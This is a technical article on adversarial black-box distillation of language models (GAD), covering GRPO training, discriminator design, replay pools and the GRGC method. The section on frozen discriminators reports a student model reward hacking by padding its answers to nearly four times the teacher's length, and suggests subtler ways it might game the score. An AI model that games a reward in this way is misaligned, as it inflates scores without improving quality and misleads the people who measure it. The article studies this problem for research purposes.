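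Researchers in control had the same difficulty explaining why adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) hypothesises that mode-seeking helps, especially when demonstrations are scarce. To separate the possible causes, it introduces an adversarial method that minimises the forward KL instead. Chi and colleagues didn't run an equivalent test.

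### How GAD differs from GAIL and AIRL

GAIL's discriminator judges one action in one situation. Ho and Ermon designed GAIL to make the learner match the expert's *occupancy measure*, which describes how often an agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. Since every action affects which situations come next, the learner has to reach the right situations as well as act correctly in them. *TAD* (2026), which applies a method similar to GAD to robots, faces the same complication because the student's actions change the observations it learns from.

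In GAD, the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is usually the only action, so there is no later situation. One could treat every token as an action, or train on long conversations in which an early reply affects what the user asks next. Either change would make the discriminator's task closer to the one GAIL was designed for.

GAIL and GAD also turn the ratio into a reward differently. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) separates estimating the log ratio, $\ell$, from choosing the reward. GAD uses $\ell$ itself, apart from the constant, and so minimises the reverse KL divergence. GAIL uses $\log(1+e^{\ell})$, which leads to the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. If the expert takes an action four times as often as the learner, the reward is 1.39 with $\ell$ and 1.61 with GAIL's formula. If the learner takes it four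 times as often as the expert, the rewards are −1.39 and 0.22. GAD's reward thus discourages actions the learner takes too often as strongly as it encourages those it takes too rarely, whereas GAIL's mostly does the latter.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces AIRL, a method meant to recover the reward the expert was pursuing, so that a new agent can learn from it in different conditions. Fu et al. rejected GAIL's discriminator for this purpose because it outputs 0.5 for everything once the learner matches the expert.

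Their discriminator has the learner's own probability built into its formula:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's probability of taking that action. The network learns only $f$, which no longer has to account for the learner's action probabilities. At the optimum, $f$ is the log of the expert's probability of taking the same action.

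Similarly, adding the student's log-probability, which is easy to compute, to GAD's ideal score would give the teacher's log-probability plus a constant. This would recover the relative probabilities of different answers to the same prompt, which the API doesn't return. But the result would still measure only how typical an answer is of the teacher, and a real discriminator would give a rough estimate at best.

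Fu and colleagues saw the same limitation in $f$. A reward that measures how likely the expert was to take each action mostly encourages mimicry, even where conditions have changed and mimicry fails. They therefore made part of the reward depend only on the situation. If the true reward also depends only on the situation, and some other assumptions hold, this part recovers the true reward up to a constant.

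The AIRL paper tested whether a learned reward still works after the body changes, using a simulated four-legged "ant". The researchers learned a reward from the intact ant, shrank and disabled its two front legs, then trained a new policy with that reward. The ant learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130.3. A policy carried over directly from GAIL scored −58.8 and failed to move forward, while training on the true reward reached 315.5. When conditions didn't change, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well.

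Restricting the reward to depend only on the situation can't help GAD. If the prompt is the only situation, such a reward gives every answer to it the same score.

GAD's score also depends on the student that the discriminator trained against, so it isn't a lasting measure of quality. Suppose A is the correct answer in the earlier example. A student that gives A 90% of the time is more accurate than the teacher, yet an ideal discriminator scores the wrong answer 0.81 points higher than A. Scores from different stages of training aren't comparable, so a rising average doesn't show that the student has improved.

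### Where the theory stops

The theorem assumes a discriminator that can give any answer any score and has seen unlimited examples. In practice, the discriminator will almost never see the same long answer from both models. If the student gives each token of a 329-token answer a probability of ½, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-99}$. The discriminator therefore can't estimate the ratio by counting how often each model gives a particular answer. It has to rely on features that recur across answers, such as tone, layout or length.

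A discriminator with no such limits could memorise the one stored answer to each prompt and treat every other answer as something the teacher never writes. Ho and Ermon objected to exact matching in control for a similar reason, that it would stop the learner from doing anything absent from a finite set of demonstrations. GAD therefore depends on the discriminator generalising across prompts.

A discriminator that judges whole sequences may overfit. Fu and colleagues tested one that scored entire trajectories and found that it overfitted easily. With 50 demonstrations per task, it was ineffective on all but the simplest task. GAD has 200,000 teacher answers and starts its discriminator from a trained language model, so it may well overfit less severely.

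The theorem also assumes that both models give every answer some probability. As the teacher's probability for an answer approaches zero, the ideal score falls without limit. If the student has a habit that the teacher never shows, the discriminator can keep widening the gap in scores for as long as it trains, and no finite score is best. It is harder for the student to learn a kind of answer that the teacher often writes and the student almost never does. Such an answer would score very highly, but the student gets that reward only if it writes one. If the student gives a kind of answer 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no example of it.

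GAD's reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), uses those groups. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction only removes the unknown constant $c(x)$, but the division changes the objective. If a group has four answers of kind A and four of kind B, the A answers get +1 and the B answers −1 after rescaling, whether the original gap was 2.77 points or 0.01. In theory the reward fades as the student approaches the teacher, but GRPO can keep magnifying the small differences that remain, including random errors in the discriminator's scores. So the student's updates no longer follow the reverse KL exactly, even with a perfect discriminator.

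Real training also seems to stop well short of a match. At a perfect match, the discriminator could do no better than chance, but in one of Ma and colleagues' GAD runs it ranked the teacher's answer above the student's 89% of the time on average. Chi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student also moved away from its teacher in length. On the chatbot test prompts, it averaged 322 tokens before distillation, 319 after SeqKD and 439 after GAD, while GPT-5-Chat averaged 329. An ideal discriminator would have penalised the extra length, which is easy to detect. The difference may come partly from how Chi and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report. They took the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose length they considered acceptable, and GPT-4o may have favoured longer answers.

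## Running the training step by step

Chi and colleagues train the student and the discriminator together, first in the warm-up and then in the adversarial phase. A comment on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, links to the code and data. Other groups have since run the method.

### Preparing the two models

At each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, its *hidden state*. The output layer normally turns this list into probabilities for the next token, but the discriminator has an extra layer, called a *head*, that turns it into a single number. The discriminator processes the prompt and the answer as one text, and its score is the head's output at the last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last hidden state can reflect the whole answer.

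The discriminator starts with the student's command of language, but its head is new, so its first scores are close to arbitrary. In a smaller run by Baseten, a company that sells computing infrastructure for AI, the discriminator at first scored the student's answers above the teacher's (*Distillation without the dark*). Presumably because these early scores are unreliable, Chi and colleagues train the discriminator alone for 10 steps before the student starts to learn.

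For the rest of the warm-up, which lasts one pass through the corpus, both models train on the same prompts. The student does ordinary SeqKD. It also writes answers for the discriminator to compare with the teacher's, but the discriminator's scores don't affect the student yet. As the student starts to imitate the teacher, the discriminator's task gets harder.

High discriminator accuracy at the start may only mean that the student and teacher are still easy to tell apart. *TAD*, the robot method, has no separate discriminator warm-up, and its student starts from fine-tuning on a different set of demonstrations. *TAD* points out that such a student need not resemble the teacher yet.

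### One adversarial step

Each step of the adversarial phase has four parts:

1. The student writes eight answers to each of 256 prompts, or 2,048 answers in total.
2. The discriminator scores every answer.
3. GRPO updates the student so that the higher-scoring answers to each prompt become more likely.
4. The discriminator trains on 2,048 pairs, each made up of one student answer and the stored teacher answer to the same prompt.

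Two passes through 200,000 prompts take about 1,560 steps. The warm-up adds about 780, and Chi and colleagues give the total as approximately 2,400.

Ma and colleagues update the discriminator before it scores the answers. Chi and colleagues update it afterwards, so the scores come from a discriminator last trained on output from the previous version of the student. One step changes either model very little, so the order probably doesn't matter much.

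The student can learn from the eight answers under GRPO only if they differ, so it samples them at a *temperature* of 0.8. At temperature 0, it would always pick the most likely token and write the same answer eight times. At temperature 1, it would follow its own probabilities. At 0.8, it favours likely tokens slightly more than that, so a 60–40 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 62–38.

For an answer with score $r_i$, GRPO's rescaled score is called the *advantage*:

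$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Some older algorithms train another large model to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which frees memory for the discriminator.

Chi and colleagues leave two safeguards out of their formula for brevity. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains students with written grading criteria instead of a discriminator, gives the complete objective. For a single token in an answer with advantage $A$, it is

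$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens in each answer, and then over the answers in the group. The ratio $\rho$ is the current student's probability for a token divided by its probability when the student wrote the answer. Clipping limits how far one batch can change the student. If $\eta$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. Chi and colleagues use the whole batch for each update. If they use it only once, every ratio is still 1 when the update is computed, so clipping has no effect.

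The KL term penalizes the student, $\pi_\theta$, for drifting away from a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Chi and colleagues set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.001, which makes the penalty very weak. If the student typically gives its tokens twice the reference's probability, the penalty is about 0.0007 per token, compared with advantages of around 1. Preventing strange text therefore depends mostly on the discriminator learning to score it lower.

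Averaging over each answer's tokens first penalizes each token of a bad 400-token answer a quarter as much as each token of an equally bad 100-token answer, which could encourage long answers. Versions of GRPO differ in how they average, and Chi and colleagues don't specify theirs, so this effect may or may not have contributed to the extra length of their students' answers.

### A worked update

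Suppose the student writes four answers instead of eight. The discriminator scores them 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.5, and gives the teacher's stored answer 2.0. The student's scores have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.56, if one divides by the number of answers as *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does in its analysis of GAD.

| Student answer's score | Advantage | Discriminator's loss | Push on the score |
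|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.34 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| 0.0 | −0.45 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| −0.5 | −1.34 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The student's update uses only the advantages. It makes the tokens of the two higher-scoring answers more likely and those of the other two less likely. All four answers scored lower than the teacher's, but this doesn't affect the update, because the advantages would be the same if the teacher's answer had scored 20.

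Cui and colleagues work out the effect in a simplified model in which the student chooses among a fixed set of answers. One update shifts the log-odds between two answers in proportion to the difference in their advantages. In the table, the log-odds between the best and worst answers therefore shift three times as much as those between the best and second-best.

The discriminator's Bradley-Terry loss averages 0.18 over the four pairs. The last column shows how strongly each pair pushes the student answer's score down. This strength equals the probability the discriminator still assigns to the student's answer being the teacher's. The push is about 3.5 times as strong on the best student answer as on the worst. All four pairs also push the teacher's score up.

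So the student becomes more likely to write the 1.0 answer just as the discriminator learns to score it lower. If the teacher also writes answers of that kind, this penalty for improving is counteracted, because the teacher's answers win other pairs and push the score back up. The two effects balance when both models write such answers equally often, as the theory predicts.

### Settings and cost

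Chi and colleagues tried learning rates, which set the size of each update, from one to five millionths. For GAD with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, they used one millionth in both phases. Plain SeqKD did better at five millionths, so they used that rate for the baseline. In training and testing, they put each prompt in a short template that introduces it as an instruction describing a task. They saved a copy of the student every 50 steps.

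Groups of eight seem large enough. Cui and colleagues doubled the group size in a GAD run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, and its score on the chatbot prompts, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B, rose only from 42.57 to 42.71. Doubling the number of prompts per step lowered the score slightly, to 42.31.

Other groups kept most of the settings but changed the scale:

| | Chi and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Baseten |
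|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student parameters (billions) | 3–14 | 7 and 8 | 1–3 | 4 |
| Prompts per step | 256 | 256 | 128 | not given |
| Warm-up steps | about 780 | 374 | about 1,500 | 110 |
| Adversarial steps | about 1,560 | 748 | about 1,500 | 2,400 |
| GPUs | 16 H100s for the largest student | 8 H200s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s or H200s |

Ma and colleagues also ran the discriminator in 32-bit precision. They don't explain why, but GRPO depends on differences between scores, and rounding could turn close scores into ties. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit training format, rounds 2.005 to 2.000.

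Training the 14-billion-parameter student took Chi and colleagues about 30 hours on 16 H100s, or 480 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1,440, not counting failed runs or the search for good settings.

Much of GAD's extra computation compared with SeqKD comes from the student's own answers, of which it writes 3.2 million in the adversarial phase. If they average 400 tokens, that is about 1.3 billion tokens, roughly 20 times as much text as the teacher supplied. The discriminator processes each answer once to score it and again to learn from it. GAD therefore uses more computation than SeqKD, although both make the same number of passes through the data and Chi and colleagues describe the two training budgets as identical.

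GAD also needs a lot of memory, because it trains two large models at once. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A 14-billion-parameter student and a discriminator of the same size would together need about 450 GB. That would fill almost six 80 GB H100s, before counting the reference model and the working memory for long answers.

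GPU time doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the student. Cui and colleagues report 62 seconds per step for a 3-billion-parameter student on eight A100s, using a modified version of GAD that adds 0.04 seconds to each step. At that rate, their 1,500 adversarial steps took about 26 hours. Both groups used about half a GPU-second per student answer, although Chi and colleagues' student was nearly five times as large. Chi and colleagues used H100s, which are faster than A100s, and this partly explains why their larger student didn't need more GPU time per answer. Differences in software and answer length may also have contributed.

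### What happened when Chi and colleagues changed the recipe

Chi and colleagues tested several of their choices by changing one and training again. GPT-4o judged the results, and 50 again means parity with its reference answers:

| Student | Training | Chatbot prompts (LMSYS) | Average of the other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | No student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
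| 7B | No discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 7B | SeqKD only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 3B | Full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | Cross-entropy discriminator loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 3B | SeqKD only | 47.5 | 46.2 |

Skipping the discriminator's warm-up hurt performance the most. The student had completed its epoch of SeqKD, but it then trained against a discriminator that had never compared two answers. The student ended up slightly below the SeqKD baseline on the chatbot prompts. Chi and colleagues say the adversarial phase barely improved it beyond its warm-up level.

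Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the score on the chatbot prompts by 1.1 points. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the large initial difference between student and teacher, which makes it too easy for the discriminator to tell them apart. But they describe both models in this run as starting from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the discriminator may have missed its warm-up too. If so, removing both warm-ups did less harm than removing only the discriminator's, which would suggest that a mismatch between the two models is worse than starting both without a warm-up.

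Chi and colleagues say that the Bradley-Terry loss made the discriminator's training more stable. Cross-entropy, the loss used in a classic GAN, trains the discriminator to score every teacher answer above zero and every student answer below it, so the same threshold has to work for requests as different as a poem and a database query. The student doesn't benefit from this shared threshold, because GRPO subtracts each group's average score. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the discriminator only has to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt.

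A larger discriminator did not improve results. It removed most of GAD's advantage over SeqKD for the 3B student and lowered the 7B student's score by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The table gives single scores without error bars, so differences of a point or more deserve more weight, though each comes from only one setting.

### Why a stronger discriminator may not help

Chi and colleagues conclude that the two models need to be well balanced. An imbalance is more likely to make the student's advantages uninformative than to shrink them, because GRPO rescales the scores and keeps the advantages at normal size even when the student is far behind the teacher. Baseten explains the warm-up with the usual argument from GANs, that a generator facing a discriminator it can't fool gets almost no training signal. The rescaling means this argument doesn't quite fit GAD.

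The discriminator's loss depends on how far the student's answers score below the teacher's, but the student learns from how its own answers score relative to one another. Cui and colleagues point out that a discriminator can get better at separating teacher from student without getting better at ranking the student's answers.

In the worked update, the discriminator's average loss was 0.18. If it had given all four student answers their average score of 0.25, the loss would have fallen to 0.16, but every advantage would have been zero and the student would have learned nothing from the prompt. Cui and colleagues prove that, for any fixed teacher score and average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

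If the teacher ends nearly every answer with an offer of further help and the untrained student never does, the discriminator can learn to look for the offer and score the teacher six points higher. With that gap, the push from each pair is only 0.0025, so the discriminator almost stops learning. All eight student answers lack the offer, so the small differences between their scores come from whatever else affects the discriminator. GRPO rescales those differences to the usual size and trains the student on them anyway.

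After the warm-up, the student might make the offer in three of its eight answers. The discriminator can then score those three higher, and the student can learn from the difference. The warm-up probably helps because it makes the teacher's habits common enough in the student's own answers for reinforcement learning to strengthen them.

An undertrained discriminator causes a similar problem. It hasn't learned to distinguish the teacher's text from the student's, so its ranking of the eight answers is mostly noise. GRPO also scales these noisy differences up to the same size as meaningful ones, so the student can lose some of what it gained from SeqKD before the discriminator improves.

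By this reasoning, a larger discriminator could do harm by finding more giveaways that all the student's answers share. Chi and colleagues' size experiment doesn't test this directly. A 7B discriminator can't start as a copy of a 3B student, so it differs in starting weights as well as size. The practical advice is easier to defend, since the larger discriminators take more compute and neither improved the student.

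### Baseten's cheaper version

Baseten used Qwen3-4B as the student and GPT-5.2 as the teacher, with about 20,000 teacher answers, a tenth of Chi and colleagues' corpus. It trained the discriminator alone for 10 steps, then both models together for 100, before the 2,400 adversarial steps. The write-up mentions both H200s and H100s, and gives the training time as about 10 hours in one place and 12 in another. With eight GPUs, that is 80 to 96 GPU-hours, less than about a fifth of what Chi and colleagues' largest student needed.

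Baseten made part of the saving by freezing all of the discriminator except its head once the adversarial phase began, so each update changed a few thousand weights instead of about 4 billion. With only the head training, the discriminator needs far less memory, and its updates take little enough compute to keep pace with the student.

This is less drastic than the fully frozen discriminator that Chi and colleagues' student learned to exploit, because the head can still reweight the features of an answer. But it can't learn to detect new ones, so if the student develops a bad habit that the hidden state doesn't capture well, the head can't penalise it.

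Baseten also capped the student's sampled answers during the warm-up at the length of the longest teacher answer in the batch, plus a small margin. Baseten says this prevents the student from "winning" early by padding its answers. That reason is puzzling, because the student learns only from the teacher's text in this phase and gains nothing from a high score.

The cap keeps very long student answers out of the comparisons, so the discriminator can't learn to use extreme length as an easy clue. But a discriminator that has never been trained on runaway answers may fail to penalise one later. If the cap cuts answers off mid-sentence, that could also become a clue.

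Baseten acknowledges that it hasn't validated either change. It reports that answer lengths stayed stable during the adversarial phase, whereas Chi and colleagues' student models wrote longer answers after GAD than after SeqKD. The cap may have helped, but Baseten also used a different student, teacher and corpus, and a discriminator with a frozen body, any of which could explain the difference.

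## Keeping the discriminator's feedback useful

A GAD run can go wrong without any visible fault, because GRPO rescales the discriminator's scores and the student keeps changing even when those scores no longer measure how closely its answers resemble the teacher's. The discriminator may be out of date, or it may stop detecting habits that the student has only temporarily dropped. It may also score the student's answers too close together to rank them, or rely on a superficial difference between the student's answers and the teacher's.

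### When the discriminator stops learning

Baseten froze most of its discriminator to save memory, but Chi and colleagues froze all of theirs to test whether it needs to keep training. They gave a student one epoch of SeqKD, then trained a discriminator on that student's answers for two epochs without updating the student. They then froze the discriminator and used its scores as the student's reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, which is four times the teacher's average length and close to the 1,536-token cap. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

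Chi and colleagues don't examine why the student exploited length in particular. One possible explanation is that SeqKD students write slightly shorter answers than the teacher, so the discriminator learned that longer answers are a little more typical of the teacher. It had probably been trained on few very long student answers, so it had little data showing where that trend ends. A discriminator that keeps training would get the long answers in its next batch, labelled as the student's, and learn to score them lower.

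Chi and colleagues report that when the discriminator kept training, the student remained stable for thousands of steps with "no sign of reward hacking". However, the only sign of reward hacking they describe is answer length. A student could pass a length check while getting worse, for example by learning to sound more confident or to add headings that the discriminator happened to score highly.

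Even in length, the students didn't fully match the teacher. On the chatbot prompts, the three Qwen students averaged between 414 and 439 tokens after GAD, 26% to 33% more than the teacher, even though Chi and colleagues chose checkpoints partly for acceptable length. They attribute the extra length to GAD preserving the student's original habits. That explanation roughly fits the 7-billion-parameter student on the Vicuna questions, where it averaged 502 tokens before distillation and 512 after, against the teacher's 379. But on the chatbot prompts, which resemble the training data, the same student went from 345 tokens to 414, so adversarial training seems to have added some length too.

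The experiment is good evidence that a fully frozen discriminator is unsafe and that continued training prevents the runaway version of the problem. It doesn't show how often the discriminator has to train, since Chi and colleagues report only updating it at every step or not at all.

### When the discriminator forgets

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers gets little practice at penalising faults the student has recently stopped showing, even though those faults could easily return. For example, suppose the student sometimes invents facts and sometimes refuses to answer. After one update, it mostly stops inventing facts and refuses to answer more often. The next discriminator batches then contain hardly any invented facts to learn from.

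Ma and colleagues call this a moving-target problem. To address it, they keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, each made up of a prompt, its teacher answer and one student answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool and half from the current student. The pooled comparisons replace fresh ones, so the discriminator processes no more text than in ordinary GAD. The student still learns only from answers it has just written, so the old answers can affect it only by changing the discriminator.

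Ma and colleagues show the effect with the earlier example, in which the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time, the student gives it 20% of the time, and the ideal gap is 2.77 points. If recent versions of the student gave A half the time, then a batch drawn equally from the pool and the current student contains A with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.35,$$

and B with probability 0.65. The ideal gap becomes

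$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65} = \log 7.43 \approx 2.01.$$

A still scores higher, but the discriminator reacts less to one unusual version of the student.

With only two kinds of answer, this smaller gap makes no difference to the student, because GRPO rescales it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the pool matters only when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which takes at least three kinds of answer. Here is the earlier case with made-up percentages:

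| Answer | Teacher | Student now | Pool | Score from fresh answers only | Score with half from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Invented fact | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.00 | −1.61 |
| Refusal | 5% | 45% | 5% | −2.20 | −1.61 |

Suppose the student writes four correct answers, one invented fact and three refusals. Without the pool, the invented fact scores above the group's average and gets an advantage of +0.41, which makes the student more likely to invent facts. With the pool, its advantage is −1.

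The pool also makes the scores wrong in one sense. The current student invents facts exactly as often as the teacher does, so the density ratio gives no reason to penalise them. The pooled discriminator penalises them for what the student used to do. Ma and colleagues analyse this as a trade-off between bias, a consistent error like this one, and variance, the random error in what the discriminator learns. If fresh-only training has variance $V_{\text{fresh}}$ and no bias, the pool gives more accurate scores when

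$$V_{\text{pool}} + B_{\text{pool}}^2 < V_{\text{fresh}}.$$

If the pool cuts the variance from 1.0 to 0.6 and adds a bias of 0.5, the total error (variance plus squared bias) falls to 0.85. With a bias of 0.7, it rises to 1.09. Ma and colleagues assume in their proof that the pool reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds. The proof therefore explains when a pool would help but doesn't establish that it helps in GAD.

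A discriminator can't reach a low loss while ignoring the pool. If it scored the pooled teacher and student answers equally, its loss on them would be 0.69, so its total loss could never fall below 0.35. But the pool covers only about 16 of the adversarial phase's 748 steps. If the student drops a habit for longer than that, the pool no longer contains examples of it.

### What the pool gained

Ma and colleagues trained two students on GPT-5-Chat's answers with ordinary GAD and with the pool, starting both from the same warm-up checkpoint. Three judging models then scored the answers. Averaged over four test sets, the pool scored higher in every case:

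| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B, GAD | Qwen2.5-7B, pool | Llama-3.1-8B, GAD | Llama-3.1-8B, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The average gains range from 1.0 to 2.0 points. The pool also scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Ma and colleagues warn against counting these as 24 independent tests, because the comparisons share prompts, reference answers and a scoring rubric. Reassuringly, the largest average gains came under Gemma, the only judge from outside the Qwen family.

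Ma and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for each student, which few studies of GAD have done. Because there are only three, they treat the standard deviation as descriptive rather than as a precise measure of uncertainty. The figure that shows the seeds labels its error bars as 95% bootstrap intervals in one place and as one standard deviation in another. Judging by the number of steps, the students trained on only about half the available corpus, so the GAD baseline may be weaker than it would be after a full run. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so readers can't tell whether the judges partly rewarded longer answers.

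They also tracked the discriminator's accuracy, the share of fresh pairs in which it scored the teacher's answer higher. In one run of each method, the pool made the accuracy steadier:

| | GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over time | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest accuracy | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Steps below 50% | 6 | 1 |

Only six of the 748 steps were bad, so preventing them probably can't explain the whole gain. Each discriminator was paired with its own student, so steadier accuracy may also come from a student that changes more smoothly. Ma and colleagues say that these figures describe the two models together.

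To compare the discriminators alone, Ma and colleagues had both score the same eight answers to each of 128 held-out prompts. The two rankings of each prompt's answers had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool had changed which answers the discriminator preferred, though not drastically. They caution that this doesn't show that the change caused the better results.

### When the scores are too close to rank

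Nearly equal scores within a group are a problem because GRPO rescales them. To measure how common they are, Cui and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each group's scores by the standard deviation of all scores at the same step, and called a group collapsed if the ratio was below 0.15. In a full GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, about 8.5% of the groups were collapsed. This share was almost the same in the first, middle and last 500 steps.

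Their proof that the Bradley-Terry loss favours equal student scores assumes that the teacher's score and the student's average are fixed. Both change in real training, and Cui and colleagues say that collapse isn't inevitable. The steady 8.5% fits this weaker claim, because a discriminator under constant, unopposed pressure to flatten its scores would produce more collapsed groups over time.

They also work out how errors in the scores affect a flat group, where the scores are close together. Errors can't change the ranking if the smallest gap between scores is more than twice the largest possible error. In the worked update, the gaps between the student's scores are 0.5, so errors of up to 0.1 can't change their order. Dividing all four scores by ten shrinks the gaps to 0.05, and the same errors can then easily reverse the order, yet GRPO still gives the top answer an advantage of about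 1.3.

Work on other kinds of training supports this diagnosis. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for language-model agents, derives a minimum error for GRPO's update on a single prompt. For a given level of noise, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the minimum error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested a remedy, leaving out the division. This improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when rewards came from a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

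But leaving out the division can hurt training. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with separate rewards for the right call and the right format. With ordinary GRPO, the models got the format right 76% of the time. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%. GAD has only one reward, so it may not fail this way. But its discriminator keeps changing, and the scale of its scores can change too. Without the division, the size of the student's updates would change with that scale.

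### Spreading the scores out

Cui and colleagues keep the division and train the discriminator to produce more widely spaced scores. Their method, Groupwise Reward Geometry Conditioning (GRGC), has two parts. The first adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. It sorts a group's scores from lowest to highest, $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(N)}$, and compares them with target values spaced like a sample from a bell curve:

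$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(r_{(j)} - \mu - q_j\big)^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average score and $q_j$ is the target distance from it. For eight answers, the targets are about 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below the average. The penalty's subscript stands for *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. Cui and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the Bradley-Terry loss.

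In the worked update, giving all four student answers the same score would lower the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.020 and raise the weighted penalty by only 0.006, so the total would fall. If the teacher's answer scored four points above the student's average instead of 1.75, equal scores would lower the Bradley-Terry loss by only 0.003, which is less than the penalty would rise. The penalty therefore has the most influence when the discriminator already separates the two models easily.

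The second part of GRGC changes the scores just before GRPO uses them. It standardises the scores within each group and raises each score's absolute value to the power 1.5, keeping the sign. GRPO then standardises the results again. In the worked update, the four advantages change from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to about 1.39, 0.27, −0.27 and −1.39. The order stays the same, but the gap between the best and second-best answers widens, and the two middle answers move closer together.

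With GRGC, the share of collapsed groups fell below 2%, and every group that still collapsed contained eight identical answers. Doubling the number of answers per prompt in ordinary GAD had a much smaller effect, reducing the share from 8.0% to 6.8% in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama student.

The fall in collapsed groups shows that the penalty worked as intended, but not that the scores rank answers better. The penalty specifies how far apart the scores should be, but not which answer should get which score, so a discriminator could satisfy it by spreading the scores according to an irrelevant feature. When Cui and colleagues added 10% noise to the advantages, the top answer stayed on top 91% of the time with GRGC and 80% of the time with GAD. This is evidence that GRGC's ranking is more stable, though it could still be wrong. The quality of the trained students is better evidence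 of whether the ranking improved.

### Results with GRGC

Cui and colleagues tested four students with 1 to 3 billion parameters. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, GRGC beat GAD by 1.3 to 2.6 points on the chatbot prompts and by 0.5 to 2.2 points on every other test set. GRGC also beat GAD when the teacher was ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0.

Some of the tests don't use a model as a judge. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions about its form, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student passed the strict version on 71.0% of prompts with GRGC and 68.4% with GAD. On Math500, a set of 500 maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 49.6% with GRGC and 44.0% with GAD, a difference of 28 problems.

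Longer answers can't explain GRGC's higher scores, because its answers were shorter than GAD's. The 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 336 tokens with GRGC and 396 with GAD, while the teacher averaged 329. The 3-billion-parameter student averaged 328 with GRGC and 438 with GAD. The 438 matches Chi and colleagues' published figure to the decimal, although Cui and colleagues describe a different way of generating test answers. Cui and colleagues may have reused that figure, in which case the comparison mixes two groups' runs. The figures for the smaller student still suggest that adversarial training doesn't have to produce longer answers.

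The test of each part alone is harder to interpret. These are the scores on the chatbot prompts after one and two adversarial passes through the data:

| Training | Qwen 3B, one pass | Qwen 3B, two passes | Qwen 1.5B, one pass | Qwen 1.5B, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | 48.44 | 48.52 | 46.05 | 46.37 |
| Spacing penalty only | 47.52 | 49.60 | 46.40 | 47.38 |
| Power step only | 48.88 | 48.95 | 46.44 | 46.69 |
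| Both (GRGC) | 50.19 | 50.27 | 47.36 | 47.70 |

After one pass, the larger student did almost a point worse with the penalty alone than with GAD. Cui and colleagues explain that early in training, the penalty organises the scores but does not yet separate the best answers, and that the power step separates them.

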